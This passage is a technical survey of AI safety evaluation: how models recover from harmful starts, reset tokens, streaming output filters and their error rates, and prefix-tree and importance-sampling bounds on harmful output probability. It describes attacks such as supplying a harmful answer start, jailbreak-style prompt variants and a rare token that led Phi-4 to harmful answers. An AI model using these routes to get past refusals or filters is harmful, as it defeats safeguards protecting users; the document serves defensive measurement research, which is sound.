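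Further fine-tuning can also weaken the effect of recovery training. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, Gemma 2's refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. Better training methods may, however, suppress unsafe tokens further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with a standard one on three models. At positions 20 to 100 of an unsafe answer, its measure of how strongly training suppresses the unsafe tokens averaged 9.0 with the staged method, up from 3.3 with the standard one.

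Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also induced refusals without retraining. Each of a chat model's turns starts with a special marker, and safety training teaches the model to either refuse or comply right after it. At regular intervals, their software copies the unfinished text, adds this marker to the copy and has the model generate up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software shows it to the user and stops. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the model continues the original text. After 500 harmful tokens, this raised Gemma 2's refusal rate to between 79% and 94%, and Claude Sonnet 4's to over 95%.

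The marker takes the model to a prefix it would not have reached through ordinary writing. These results show that the model can still refuse, while the rates without the marker show how seldom it does so unaided. In all of these tests, the harmful start came from outside the model. A model may react differently to harmful text it wrote itself, either because such text is more natural for it to continue or because the text contains fewer obvious warning signs.

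### Erasing the draft

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, gave models a way to withdraw what they had written. They added a reset token to the vocabulary, which works as follows:

1. The model writes its answer as usual, but can produce the reset token at any step.
2. After a reset, it begins a new answer. The old draft stays in its context, which can help it write a safer one.
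3. When the model has finished, the software deletes everything up to and including the reset token and returns the rest.

To teach this, they cut harmful answers at points where a safety classifier already judged the text unsafe, then trained the model to continue with a reset and a safe answer. A second round of training used pairs of answers to reward useful resets and discourage unnecessary ones. This round raised the share of test prompts on which Llama 3 8B reset from 0.2% to 49.9%.

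The researchers tested the models on 1,033 prompts, most of them harmful requests. These are the shares of prompts that led to an unsafe final answer:

| Model | Greedy decoding | One sample at T = 1 | At least one of ten samples at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary training | 5.2% | 14.4% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B, with resets | 1.5% | 2.8% | 16% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary training | 10.8% | 25.2% | Over 80% |
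| Gemma 2 2B, with resets | 6.1% | 7.6% | 39% |

(The paper's abstract gives 6.1% for the ordinary Llama model, which doesn't match its own results table.) Resets helped most under sampling, where an unlucky first token can lead to a harmful answer. They also helped when the researchers supplied the harmful start, reducing unsafe answers from 85% to 2.6% for Llama and from 50% to 12% for Gemma. But the most effective of the four attacks they tried still succeeded on 37% of prompts for Llama and 60% for Gemma.

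Both models reset on nearly half of the prompts or more, far more often than the ordinary models gave unsafe answers. Zhang, Chi and colleagues conclude that some resets discard drafts that were still safe. On these prompts, resets delayed the first usable text by about a second and reduced the output of useful tokens by about 12%.

Later methods discard less than a full reset. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) lets the model go back to any earlier point and replace the harmful passage, which saves the rest of a long answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model names the type of violation and then the number of tokens to go back. On the prefix tree, these methods return the visible answer to an earlier prefix on the same branch instead of to the root. In the original reset method, the model's full context still contains the draft, so the exact state has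 to include both the draft and the visible answer.

### Recovery in hidden reasoning

Providers often hide the reasoning of "thinking" models, so such a model can write something harmful and return to safe text before the user sees any output. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes the reverse, in which models recognise the risk in a request but their later reasoning leads them to answer it. To correct this, the paper proposes training on reasoning that ends with a self-check of the earlier steps.

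A small intervention is often enough to return a model to safe text. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) scored the safety of six open models' reasoning as the models wrote it, and inserted a short reminder to think safely when the score crossed a threshold. On one set of attacks against LlamaV-o1, this reduced the success rate from 63% to 6%, with almost no change in the model's accuracy on mathematics problems. A reminder in the first one to three steps was usually enough. As with the marker, this measures how easily a model can be steered out of harmful reasoning, but is little evidence of how often it would leave by itself.

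Other methods try to build recovery into the model. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains models on unsafe reasoning they produced themselves, which avoids the problem of harmful starts from outside. *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (Li and Kim, 2025) has the model reassess both the request and its own text during generation, which adds less than 20% overhead.

These studies use different definitions of a return:

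| Study | What counts as a return | What a reader of the live text may already have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | A continuation that the judge considers harmless | The harmful start |
| Zhang, Estornell and colleagues | A refusal phrase within 50 tokens | The harmful start |
| Zhang, Chi and colleagues | A safe answer after the reset | The draft, unless the software withholds it |
| Ghosal and colleagues | A safe output after unsafe reasoning | The reasoning, if the provider shows it |

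Suppose a model writes 60 tokens of usable harmful instructions, resets and then refuses. A judge that sees only the final answer would count this as a recovery. But if the software displayed each token as it arrived, the reader already has the instructions, so the text has entered the harmful set and no later token can undo that. Because a reset can come at any point, the software can reliably hide a discarded draft only by withholding all text until the answer is complete.

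### Stopping the text from outside

A filter that halts an answer adds an absorbing "stopped" state, which the chain can enter from harmless prefixes as well as harmful ones. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) trained a filter that estimates at each token the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. It triggers if this probability reaches 0.975 on one token or 0.70 on two tokens in a row, and the verdict is then final. *TRACE* (2026) instead makes harm permanent with a cumulative risk score that cannot fall as the text continues.

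A filter of this kind has many chances to raise a false alarm. With an independent 0.1% chance at each token, it would stop a third of harmless 400-token answers. For this reason, *SentGuard* (2026) counts a harmless answer as a false positive if the filter flags it at any point.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured this effect. They trained one filter on complete answers and another, the Streaming Content Monitor, to judge unfinished ones. The table compares their 7-billion-parameter filters with HaloGuard 2.0, which has 0.8 billion parameters:

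| Filter | Test set | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on complete answers, judging once at the end | FineHarm | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| The same type of filter, judging at every token | FineHarm | 36.8% | 1.6% |
| Streaming Content Monitor | FineHarm | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | WildGuardTest | 4.9% | 30.1% |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | XSTest | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Aegis 2.0 | 27.0% | 7.9% |

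The Streaming Content Monitor did best, but Li and colleagues tested it on the same kind of data they trained it on. The HaloGuard results show how much a single filter's error rates can vary between test sets.

These figures count a harmful answer as caught even if the filter stops it late. The Streaming Content Monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. Harmful answers in its dataset average about 415 words, so a reader would typically see around 75 words first, some of them harmless. When Li and colleagues required more suspicious tokens to trigger a stop, the share of stops that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful answers caught fell from 99% to 91%.

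A filter can score well without tracking the answer. In the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0, 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token, so the filter could learn to judge the prompt rather than the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested the filter trained on this set with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful, and it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. They then added training data in which about half of the harmful answers began with safe text.

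False stops are much rarer in everyday use, where few requests are borderline. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that filters developed at Anthropic increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version flagged 0.05% of real traffic. That paper doesn't give a comparable rate of missed harmful answers, but in more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attacker got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

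Filters also make natural recovery harder to observe. Suppose a model has a 1.7% chance per token of leaving harmful text, as the Gemma 2 results with recovery training suggest, and a filter has a 10% chance per token of stopping it. The filter then acts first about 85% of the time. Logs from a filtered system would therefore contain few recoveries even if the model were capable of them.

### A diffusion model of severity

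Instead of labelling text as safe or harmful, one can give it a severity score and ask whether the score tends to rise or fall. Carson (2025), in *A Stochastic Dynamical Theory of LLM Self-Adversariality*, proposes an equation for a severity *x* between 0 and 1:

dx = μ(x) dt + σ(x) dW.

Over a short stretch of text, severity changes by an average amount set by the drift μ, plus random noise of size σ. The proposed drift is

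μ(x) = αx(1 − x) − βx² + γ.

Here α is the tendency of harmful text to reinforce itself, β is the strength of safety training, and γ is a small constant tendency for bias to appear. The noise, σ₀ + σ₁x, grows with severity. Carson argues that the model has two regimes. If β is larger than α, severity returns to a low level. If α is larger, severity keeps rising towards 1 once it passes a threshold of (α − β)/(α + β).

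The equation does not have this threshold. Multiplying out the drift gives γ + αx − (α + β)x². For positive α and β and a small positive γ, the drift is positive below a single level, close to α/(α + β), and negative above it, so severity settles around that level wherever it starts. The level rises smoothly as α grows relative to β, including at the point where they are equal.

The average first-passage time to a harmful level, *T*(x), satisfies

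μ(x)T′(x) + ½σ(x)²T″(x) = −1,

with *T* equal to 0 at the harmful level and, if severity reflects at zero, T′(0) = 0. Carson describes this approach but gives no numerical results. With the constants from the paper's simulations (γ = 0.01, σ₀ = 0.05 and σ₁ = 0.1) and a harmful level of 0.8, the approximate averages from a start at zero are:

| α | β | Level at which severity settles | Average time to reach 0.8 |
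|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.34 | 10¹³ |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 10⁵ |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 10 |

The unit of time is arbitrary, because nobody has established how many tokens it represents. The wait for severity to reach 0.8 varies enormously, even though there is no threshold, because random noise has to push severity further above its usual level in some cases than in others. In all three cases severity is certain to reach 0.8 eventually, and the drift then pulls it back down. In the supposed runaway regime, severity therefore reaches harmful levels often, but it can always come back down.

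A true threshold would need a different drift, such as kx(x − a)(1 − x) with *k* positive and *a* between 0 and 1. This pulls severity towards 0 when it is below *a* and towards 1 when it is above. Deciding which drift is more accurate would take data, and Carson did not fit the equation to any real model. Researchers could do so by scoring the severity of many unfinished texts and measuring how, at each level, the score changes over the next few sentences.

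They would also need to check whether severity alone can predict what comes next. The tests on Gemma 2 suggest it can't, because even with recovery training the model refused less often after a longer harmful start. Unless the later parts of those answers were also more severe, the chance of returning to safe text depends on how long the text has already been harmful, which a severity score doesn't measure.

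## Adding up harmful continuations in the prefix tree

An equation for severity, or a table of transitions between labels, replaces the language model with something simpler. The methods in this section instead keep the exact chain over prefixes but explore only part of it. The probability of an answer is the product of its next-token probabilities, so we can calculate it without sampling the answer. Adding up these probabilities over all harmful answers gives the hitting probability from the prompt. There are too many answers to include them all, so the methods differ mainly in which branches of the prefix tree they explore and how they treat the rest.

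### Pruning the tree

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) introduces LLMChecker, a tool that follows only the most likely tokens at each step. It keeps tokens in order of decreasing probability until their combined probability reaches α or it has kept *k* of them. The remaining probability goes to an extra absorbing state. After *L* steps, the tree has at most k^L full-length branches.

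The result is a finite Markov chain, which they pass to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. Storm takes the chain and a formal statement, such as that the text eventually contains a certain phrase, and computes the exact probability that the statement is true. The statements use probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can also express that something holds at every step.

Gross and colleagues tested gender bias, sentiment, readability and copying, but not responses to dangerous requests. When they gave Gemma-7B the opening words of *Lolita*, its next five tokens closely matched the novel with probability 33%, compared with 6% for the smaller Gemma-2B. The trees grew quickly. With α = 0.8 and k = 15, a five-token analysis of Mistral-7B needed about 255,000 states and 13 hours. No analysis went deeper than ten tokens.

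Kapoor and colleagues use the same pruning rule for harmful requests, but run the model on all prefixes of the same length together. They don't use Storm, because on a tree the averaging rule from the first section gives the answer in one backward pass. With their stated settings of α = 0.99, k = 2 and L = 8, the tree has at most 256 full-length branches, and the model needs eight rounds of computation to build it.

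### Harmful probability behind a refusal

Kapoor and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Under greedy decoding, all four models refused. The harmful continuations in the tree still had a total probability of 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for each of two Qwen 2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B. A test based only on the greedy answers would have rated the four models equally safe.

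Sampling leads to the same conclusion. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) drew 1,024 answers to a request from the same test set and found considerably more toxicity than greedy decoding had shown.

To check whether the tree predicts real outputs, Kapoor and colleagues compared it with sampled answers to 540 prompts per model (30 of the requests, each in 18 versions designed to get past a refusal). They sampled 100 answers to each prompt and had a different judge count the harmful ones. They ranked the prompts by harmful probability in the tree and by harm rate in the samples. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.53 for Llama, 0.61 for Mistral, and 0.72 and 0.73 for the two Qwen models, where 1 would mean the same order.

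The tree is therefore useful for deciding which prompts to test further, but the correlation doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate. It also comes from prompts written to produce harm, so it is little evidence about the plain requests, where three of the models had values below 0.5%. A hundred samples would be too few to check those values well anyway, because if 0.4% of answers are harmful, 100 samples will contain no harmful answer 67% of the time.

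### What pruning costs

Kapoor and colleagues point out that one can treat all the discarded probability as moving to an absorbing state called "unknown". Some of the discarded continuations may be harmful, and possibly all of them. The true probability of harm within *L* tokens, by the same judge, therefore lies between

harm and harm + unknown.

If the kept tokens have a combined probability of at least α at every step, the tree retains at least α^L of the total. This guarantee weakens quickly with length:

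| Kept at each step | Guaranteed over 8 tokens | Over 100 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 43.0% | 0.003% | Almost nothing |

These are minimums, and a tree usually keeps more probability than this because one token often has nearly all of it in real text. But a threshold of 99%, which works well for eight tokens, guarantees almost nothing for an answer of ordinary length. Raising the threshold to 99.99% means keeping many more tokens at each step, which makes the tree too large to build.

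The cap of k = 2 removes even the eight-token guarantee. Whenever the two most likely tokens have a combined probability below 99%, the tree keeps less than α at that step. If their combined probability is 90% at every step, the unknown state holds 57% of the probability after eight tokens. With a harmful total of 0.4%, the true value could then be anywhere between 0.4% and about 57%.

Kapoor and colleagues don't report the unknown probability, so their figures are lower bounds without matching upper bounds. A model that spreads its probability over many tokens loses more of it to the cap, so it can look safer than a model that concentrates its probability on a few. Reporting the unknown share would take no extra work, because it is one minus the total probability of the kept branches.

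Gross and colleagues measured the effect of the cap on a two-token continuation by Gemma-2B with α = 0.9. Raising *k* from 9 to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637, and the measured probability that the text referred to a man rose from 0.4% to 0.5%. The lower cap had therefore excluded roughly a fifth of that probability after only two tokens.

### Lower bounds for rare harm

The ordinary alternative is to sample answers and compute a confidence interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, works for any number of samples. Suppose *x* of *n* answers are harmful. For a 95% interval, the lower limit is the harm rate at which *x* or more harmful answers would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which *x* or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. If no answer is harmful, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is

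1 − 0.025^(1/n),

or about 3.7/n when *n* is large. After 69 harmless answers, the harm rate could still be as high as 5.2%. Bringing the upper limit down to one in a million would take about 3.7 million harmless answers.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the prefix tree to obtain a lower bound above zero on the probability of harm, even when sampling finds no harm. The method requires the harmful set to be closed, so the search can stop at a harmful prefix and count its whole probability as harmful. No answer can pass through two of these stopping points, so their probabilities can be added without double counting. Unexplored branches can only increase the total, so it is a valid lower bound whichever branches the search explores, although a poor choice of branches will make it very low.

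Their search works as follows:

1. An unrestricted model supplies 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the request. The difference between the average internal activations for the two groups gives a "harmful direction".
2. Each unfinished branch *y* gets the score (b/length + Σ similarity) × P(y). The sum runs over the model's layers and measures how closely the activations for *y* point in the harmful direction. The constant *b* gives short branches a chance even if they don't look harmful yet.
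3. The program takes the branch with the highest score and extends it by each of the *K* most likely tokens. If an extension is harmful, the program adds its probability to the bound. Otherwise the extension becomes a new branch.
4. Once half the budget is gone, the program completes promising branches by repeatedly adding the most likely token, until the text becomes harmful or reaches 128 tokens.

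The published pseudocode for the last step never removes a finished branch, so it could count the same harmful branch more than once. The bound is valid only if the actual program avoids this.

Nazeri and colleagues gave sampling and the tree search the same budget of 1,000 generated tokens. These are four of their results, all for requests for dangerous information, at a temperature of 1.0 and K = 10:

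| Request and model | Harmful share of sampled answers | 95% interval from sampling | Lower bound from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% to 5.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| B, Phi-4 | 0% | 0% to 26.4% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| C, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% | 2.4% to 20.7% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| D, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7% | 0.6% to 16.1% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

For request A, the tree proves that harm is possible, which sampling could not do. But the true probability could be anywhere between about 4 in 10 million and 5%, bounds that differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The search also returns harmful answers, which developers can use for further training. With Phi-4, it found a strange opening token, "IAA", that the model rarely chose but that led to harmful answers.

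The tree's lower bounds can be very loose. For requests C and D, harmful continuations were common enough to appear in a few dozen samples, and for request C the lower limit from sampling is millions of times higher than the tree's. A low bound from the tree is therefore not evidence that a request is safe.

One reason for such low bounds is that a long answer can take many forms. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a particular 50-token answer has a probability of only about 1 in 70,000. It would take some 6,000 harmful answers like it to make up a harm rate of 8.6%, and a search with a budget of 1,000 tokens can find only a handful. (At a temperature of 0.2, the bound for request A fell to 4 × 10⁻¹⁹.)

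The same approach works much better for text that a model has memorised, because a memorised passage has a few very likely versions, whereas a model can word dangerous instructions in countless ways. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) computes lower bounds on the chance that a model reproduces a passage with at most a few changes. At each step, the search keeps the most likely partial continuations, typically 20. In one example from *The Great Gatsby*, three versions of the passage had a combined probability of 36%. In another, the search found 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples, using about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

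### Bounds from both sides

A lower bound can show that a prompt is risky but never that it is safe. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) also computes an upper bound by tracking all the unresolved probability. Its program always extends the most probable unfinished prefix, whether or not it looks harmful.

In their worked example, a user asks for a command that lists the files in a folder. An answer counts as harmful if it contains a command that deletes files or changes their permissions, or if it mentions the system's password file. After running the model on eight prefixes, the program has found safe answers with a total probability of 58% and harmful ones with 9%. The other 33% is unresolved, so the probability of harm is between 9% and 42%. If the judge can also check unfinished answers, it catches both kinds of dangerous command at the first word. The lower bound then rises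 to 17%, and the program runs the model three fewer times.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that exploring the most likely prefix first takes the fewest model runs needed to leave no unfinished prefix with a probability above a chosen cut-off. Any method has to run the model on every prefix above the cut-off. A prefix is never more likely than a shorter one it extends, so a program that always takes the most likely prefix reaches all of these before any others. The gap between the bounds can still be large, because many unlikely prefixes can together have a large probability.

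The tests covered insecure code and toxic text, with answers of at most 32 tokens and instructions that encouraged the model to misbehave. The next table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over 300 prompts per task. The last column, calculated for comparison, gives the widest possible 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from using the same number of model runs to sample 32-token answers.

| Task | Cut-off | Model runs per prompt | Gap between the bounds | Widest interval from sampling |
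|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 1 in 100 | 219 | 39 points | 72 points |
| Insecure code | 1 in 1,000 | 1,161 | 25 points | 34 points |
| Insecure code | 1 in 10,000 | 6,126 | 15 points | 15 points |
| Toxic text | 1 in 100 | 82 | 27 points | 90 points |
| Toxic text | 1 in 1,000 | 561 | 22 points | 48 points |
| Toxic text | 1 in 10,000 | 4,068 | 18 points | 18 points |

With few runs, the tree gives much narrower bounds, and they are certain instead of 95% certain. Sampling catches up as the budget grows, because its interval shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, while the tree has to process more and more prefixes, each with less probability. Sampling would probably catch up sooner for longer answers. Wadhwa and colleagues compared their method with a different form of sampling, which adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers it has seen. This makes sampling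 look weaker than it is, because repeated answers add nothing to the total and the method doesn't use what the samples imply about unseen answers.

They also ran their own version of the search by Nazeri and colleagues with a similar budget. For toxic text from Gemma-3-12B, it proved an average harm probability of at least 34%, compared with at least 70% from exploring the most likely prefixes first. Both figures are far above the bounds in the earlier table. The answers were shorter and harm was very common, so a few likely branches contained much of it. The harmful direction may be more useful when harm is rare, but this comparison doesn't test that.

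Even clear refusals are hard to certify as safe. Wadhwa and colleagues examined 301 cases in which the reasoning of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request. They could prove for only one of them that the answer had at least a 90% probability of being non-toxic. A refusal can be worded in many ways, and each wording was too unlikely for the search to resolve.

The gap is much smaller for the settings that deployed systems often use. At a temperature of 0.7, with top-p of 0.8 and top-k of 20, it fell to 1.1 points for insecure code and 3.6 points for toxic text, because these settings concentrate the probability on fewer branches. These results are valid only for those settings, and any others require a new calculation. For long answers and very rare harm, where exact bounds are too loose, weighted sampling (covered in the next section) offers estimates instead.

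### What the judge can tell from a few tokens

All these bounds are on the probability that the judge labels a continuation harmful. If the judge is poor, even an exact calculation can be far from the probability of actual harm. Nazeri and colleagues mostly used lists of forbidden words. A word list is fast, always gives the same verdict and makes the harmful set closed. But it flags refusals that mention a forbidden word and misses harmful instructions that avoid all of them. One of their lists included "fire" and "tunnel", which can appear in harmless text. One flagged answer would have been useless to an attacker because it listed the requested product as one of its own ingredients.

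A trained classifier can use more than single words, but someone has to choose the score at which it counts text as harmful. When Wadhwa and colleagues raised this threshold for toxicity from 0.4 to 0.8 in an earlier set of tests on 318 prompts, the number of prompts on which they could prove that Llama 3.1 8B was risky fell from 243 to 201. Both results were mathematically valid, but they used different definitions of toxicity.

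Kapoor and colleagues used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters as the judge. With L = 8, it judges an answer by its first eight tokens, which are enough for a model to agree to help but hardly enough for usable instructions. The harmful probability of 0.211 for Mistral-7B is therefore closer to the chance that the model starts to comply than to the chance that it produces something dangerous.

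For many models, the opening of a response is a good guide to the rest. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that 87 of 91 greedy refusals by a Qwen2.5 model began with the same words, "I'm sorry, but I". In all seven models it examined, a simple classifier using only the model's activations at the end of the prompt could predict almost perfectly whether the greedy answer would be a refusal.

However, an answer's opening can make it look safer or more harmful than it is. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) studied a coding model after fine-tuning on harmful data. For 68 requests, the model's initial probability of refusing was between 0.6 and 0.9, yet 52 of them led to harmful continuations. An eight-token test could count such answers as safe. It could also count harmless answers as harmful, because in the Llama 2 tests described in the previous section, the model returned to harmless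 text in 58% of cases after five harmful tokens. To find out which error is more common, researchers could let the model finish a sample of the eight-token branches and judge the complete answers.

All of these methods also need the model's token probabilities. Wadhwa and colleagues note that their program therefore works for open models and for developers testing their own models, but not for outsiders who can reach a model only through a provider's interface. In principle, the probabilities of the few most likely tokens would be enough for valid bounds, because the remaining probability can be counted as unknown. But the provider would also have to let outsiders continue from any prefix they choose, and attackers could use the same access to supply a harmful start to an answer for the model to continue.

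## Estimating rare harmful outputs by weighted sampling

Bounds from the prefix tree are loose for long responses because the probability of harm is spread over many wordings. Sampling avoids this problem but is slow when harm is rare. Let *h* be the probability that a response is harmful, which is the hitting probability from the prompt. The share of harmful responses among *n* samples has a relative standard error of about 1/√(nh), so an error of 10% requires about 100/h samples. If *h* is 1 in 10,000, that is a million responses. Even a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful response requires about 30,000 samples.

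Importance sampling reduces these numbers by drawing the responses from a different model, the proposal, which produces harm more often than the target model. Each harmful response *x* counts as its likelihood ratio, or weight,

w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

where p(x) is the target's probability of writing the whole response and q(x) is the proposal's. Harmless responses count as zero, and the average over all samples is the estimate of *h*. If the proposal writes some harmful response a thousand times as often as the target, each copy counts for a thousandth. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as the proposal can write every harmful response that the target can. How far off a single estimate is likely to be depends on the proposal.

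### The ideal proposal

The best proposal generates only harmful responses, with the same relative probabilities as the target, so q(x) = p(x)/h for each harmful response x. Every weight then equals h, so a single sample gives h exactly.

Bayes' rule shows how to write such responses one step at a time. Given that the text will eventually turn harmful, the probability of moving from state *s* to *s*′ is

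P*(s, s′) = P(s, s′) × h(s′)/h(s).

This is Doob's transform. It multiplies each next-step probability by h(s′)/h(s), the hitting probability after the step divided by the hitting probability before it. The new probabilities add up to 1 because h(s) is the average of h(s′) over the possible next states. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves the formula for a language model's next-token probabilities.

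In the three-label example from the first section, the hitting probability is 1/22 from safe and 5/22 from risky. A step from safe to risky multiplies it by 5, and a step from risky to harmful multiplies it by 4.4. The transform changes the table as follows:

| Present sentence | Next: safe | Next: risky | Next: harmful | Text ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.02 → 0.10 | 0 → 0 | 0.08 → 0 |
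| Risky | 0.30 → 0.06 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.10 → 0.44 | 0.10 → 0 |

Every text now ends in harm. The sequence safe, safe, risky, harmful had probability 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0018 and now has probability 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.44 = 0.0396. Its weight is 0.0018/0.0396, or 4.5%, which is the hitting probability from safe. Every other harmful sequence that starts from safe has the same weight, because the intermediate values of *h* cancel.

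The formula requires the hitting probabilities that we want to estimate, as Ridder (2010) points out in *Asymptotic optimality of the cross-entropy method for Markov chain problems*. For a chain with few states, the cross-entropy method avoids this problem. It starts with a rough proposal, collects the runs that end in failure, resets each transition probability to its weighted frequency in those runs, and repeats. Ridder proves that the exact frequencies are the same as Doob's transform. In a simulated queue, ten rounds followed by 1,000 samples kept the relative error under control even for an event with a probability of about 10⁻²⁵. Rarity alone therefore doesn't prevent estimation if we can learn a good approximation to *h*. *LatticeBridge* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is infeasible for a neural sequence model because the model's internal state varies continuously.

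### Learned prefix scores

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, trained a network to score unfinished texts by what is likely to follow. They call such a score a twist. If the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on the finished text, the ideal twist is proportional to the hitting probability. Their method works on a group of texts at once:

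1. Extend each unfinished text by one token.
2. Give each text a weight equal to its new score divided by its old one. If the tokens come from a proposal, multiply this by the likelihood ratio of the new token.
3. Draw a new group of the same size from these texts, in proportion to their weights. Promising texts are likely to appear several times, while others disappear.
4. At the last token, use the judge's verdict in place of the score. The product of the average weights from all the steps is the estimate of *h*.

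With perfect scores in the three-label example, a text that has just turned risky gets on average five times as many copies as one that has stayed safe. Poor scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Unlike the barrier function *V*, a twist therefore needs no guarantee at every prefix, and the predictive filter of Kavumba and colleagues could serve as a twist.

Later work uses similar methods for training and for other kinds of rare output. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a proposal to find bad outputs, then trains the target model to make them less likely.

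In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly cut a response short, had the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version by a rule that favours extreme values of a chosen measure. They tested this on a small model of children's stories, looking for text that is very hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, their method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could detect. But in the extreme tail, some estimates changed by nearly their own size when the researchers doubled the length of the runs. Many of the extreme texts were also repetition loops, with one syllable repeated dozens of times. The method needs only the model's responses, but it works best with a measure that changes gradually, so a judge that labels nearly everything "harmless" cannot guide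 the search towards harmful responses.

### Why long texts make the weights unstable

The weight of a response is the product of one ratio per token, so small mismatches between the two models multiply, and a few responses can have enormous weights.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that the number of samples needed is roughly e^D. For a rare event, *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal proposal and the actual one, which is the average of ln(p(x)/(h·q(x))) over the target's harmful responses. If the mismatch per token stays the same, *D* grows in proportion to length and the number of samples grows exponentially. They illustrate this with coin tosses. If we toss a fair coin to learn about one that lands heads 60% of the time, *D* is about 0.02 per toss, so we need roughly 7 samples for sequences of 100 tosses,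 24,000 for 500 and 560 million for 1,000.

A proposal can also move towards harm too quickly. Suppose that in the three-label example it moves from safe to risky with probability 0.30 instead of the ideal 0.10, so it stays safe with probability 0.70, and its other transitions are ideal. Each additional safe sentence then multiplies the weight by 0.90/0.70, so a text with 20 more of them has about 150 times the weight. The estimate is still unbiased, but its variance is infinite. About five samples in six have a weight below the true value of 4.5%, while rare texts with a long safe opening have weights large enough to bring the expected average up to that value. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives another example with infinite variance and finite *D*, in which the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis still applies.

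With too few samples, the estimate is therefore usually too low. The sampled weights may also vary little because the responses with the largest weights are missing, so Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using the variance of the sampled weights to check whether an estimate has converged. Underestimation is the worse error in a safety test, because a poor proposal makes the model look safer than it is.

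Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, used importance sampling to estimate first-passage probabilities, such as the chance that a given token first appears at step *K*. Their proposal bans the token before that step. The gain over plain sampling was largest for short horizons and mostly disappeared for longer ones. Importance sampling still did much better than beam search, which adds up the probabilities of the most likely sequences. For GPT-2 at a horizon of four tokens, the median error was 13%, compared with 82% for beam search. Higher temperatures made beam search worse and sampling better, because they spread the probability over more sequences. On the smaller models, the best method was a hybrid that added up the most likely sequences exactly and sampled the rest. This type of proposal works when harm is defined by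 a list of forbidden tokens, but not when a judge has to read the whole response.

### Rare harm in five models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling with such a judge. They began by measuring how much ordinary tests miss. They gave five open models 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without any jailbreak. Each model wrote one greedy response per query and 10,000 responses at a temperature of 1.0. These are the shares of queries with at least one harmful response:

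| Model | Greedy response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

False alarms from the judge could account for some of this increase. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless responses, 63% of queries would have at least one flagged response even if the model never wrote anything harmful. Olmo's result of 17.9% suggests a lower false-alarm rate, at most about 1 in 50,000. But other models word their refusals differently, and some of these may be harder for the judge to classify.

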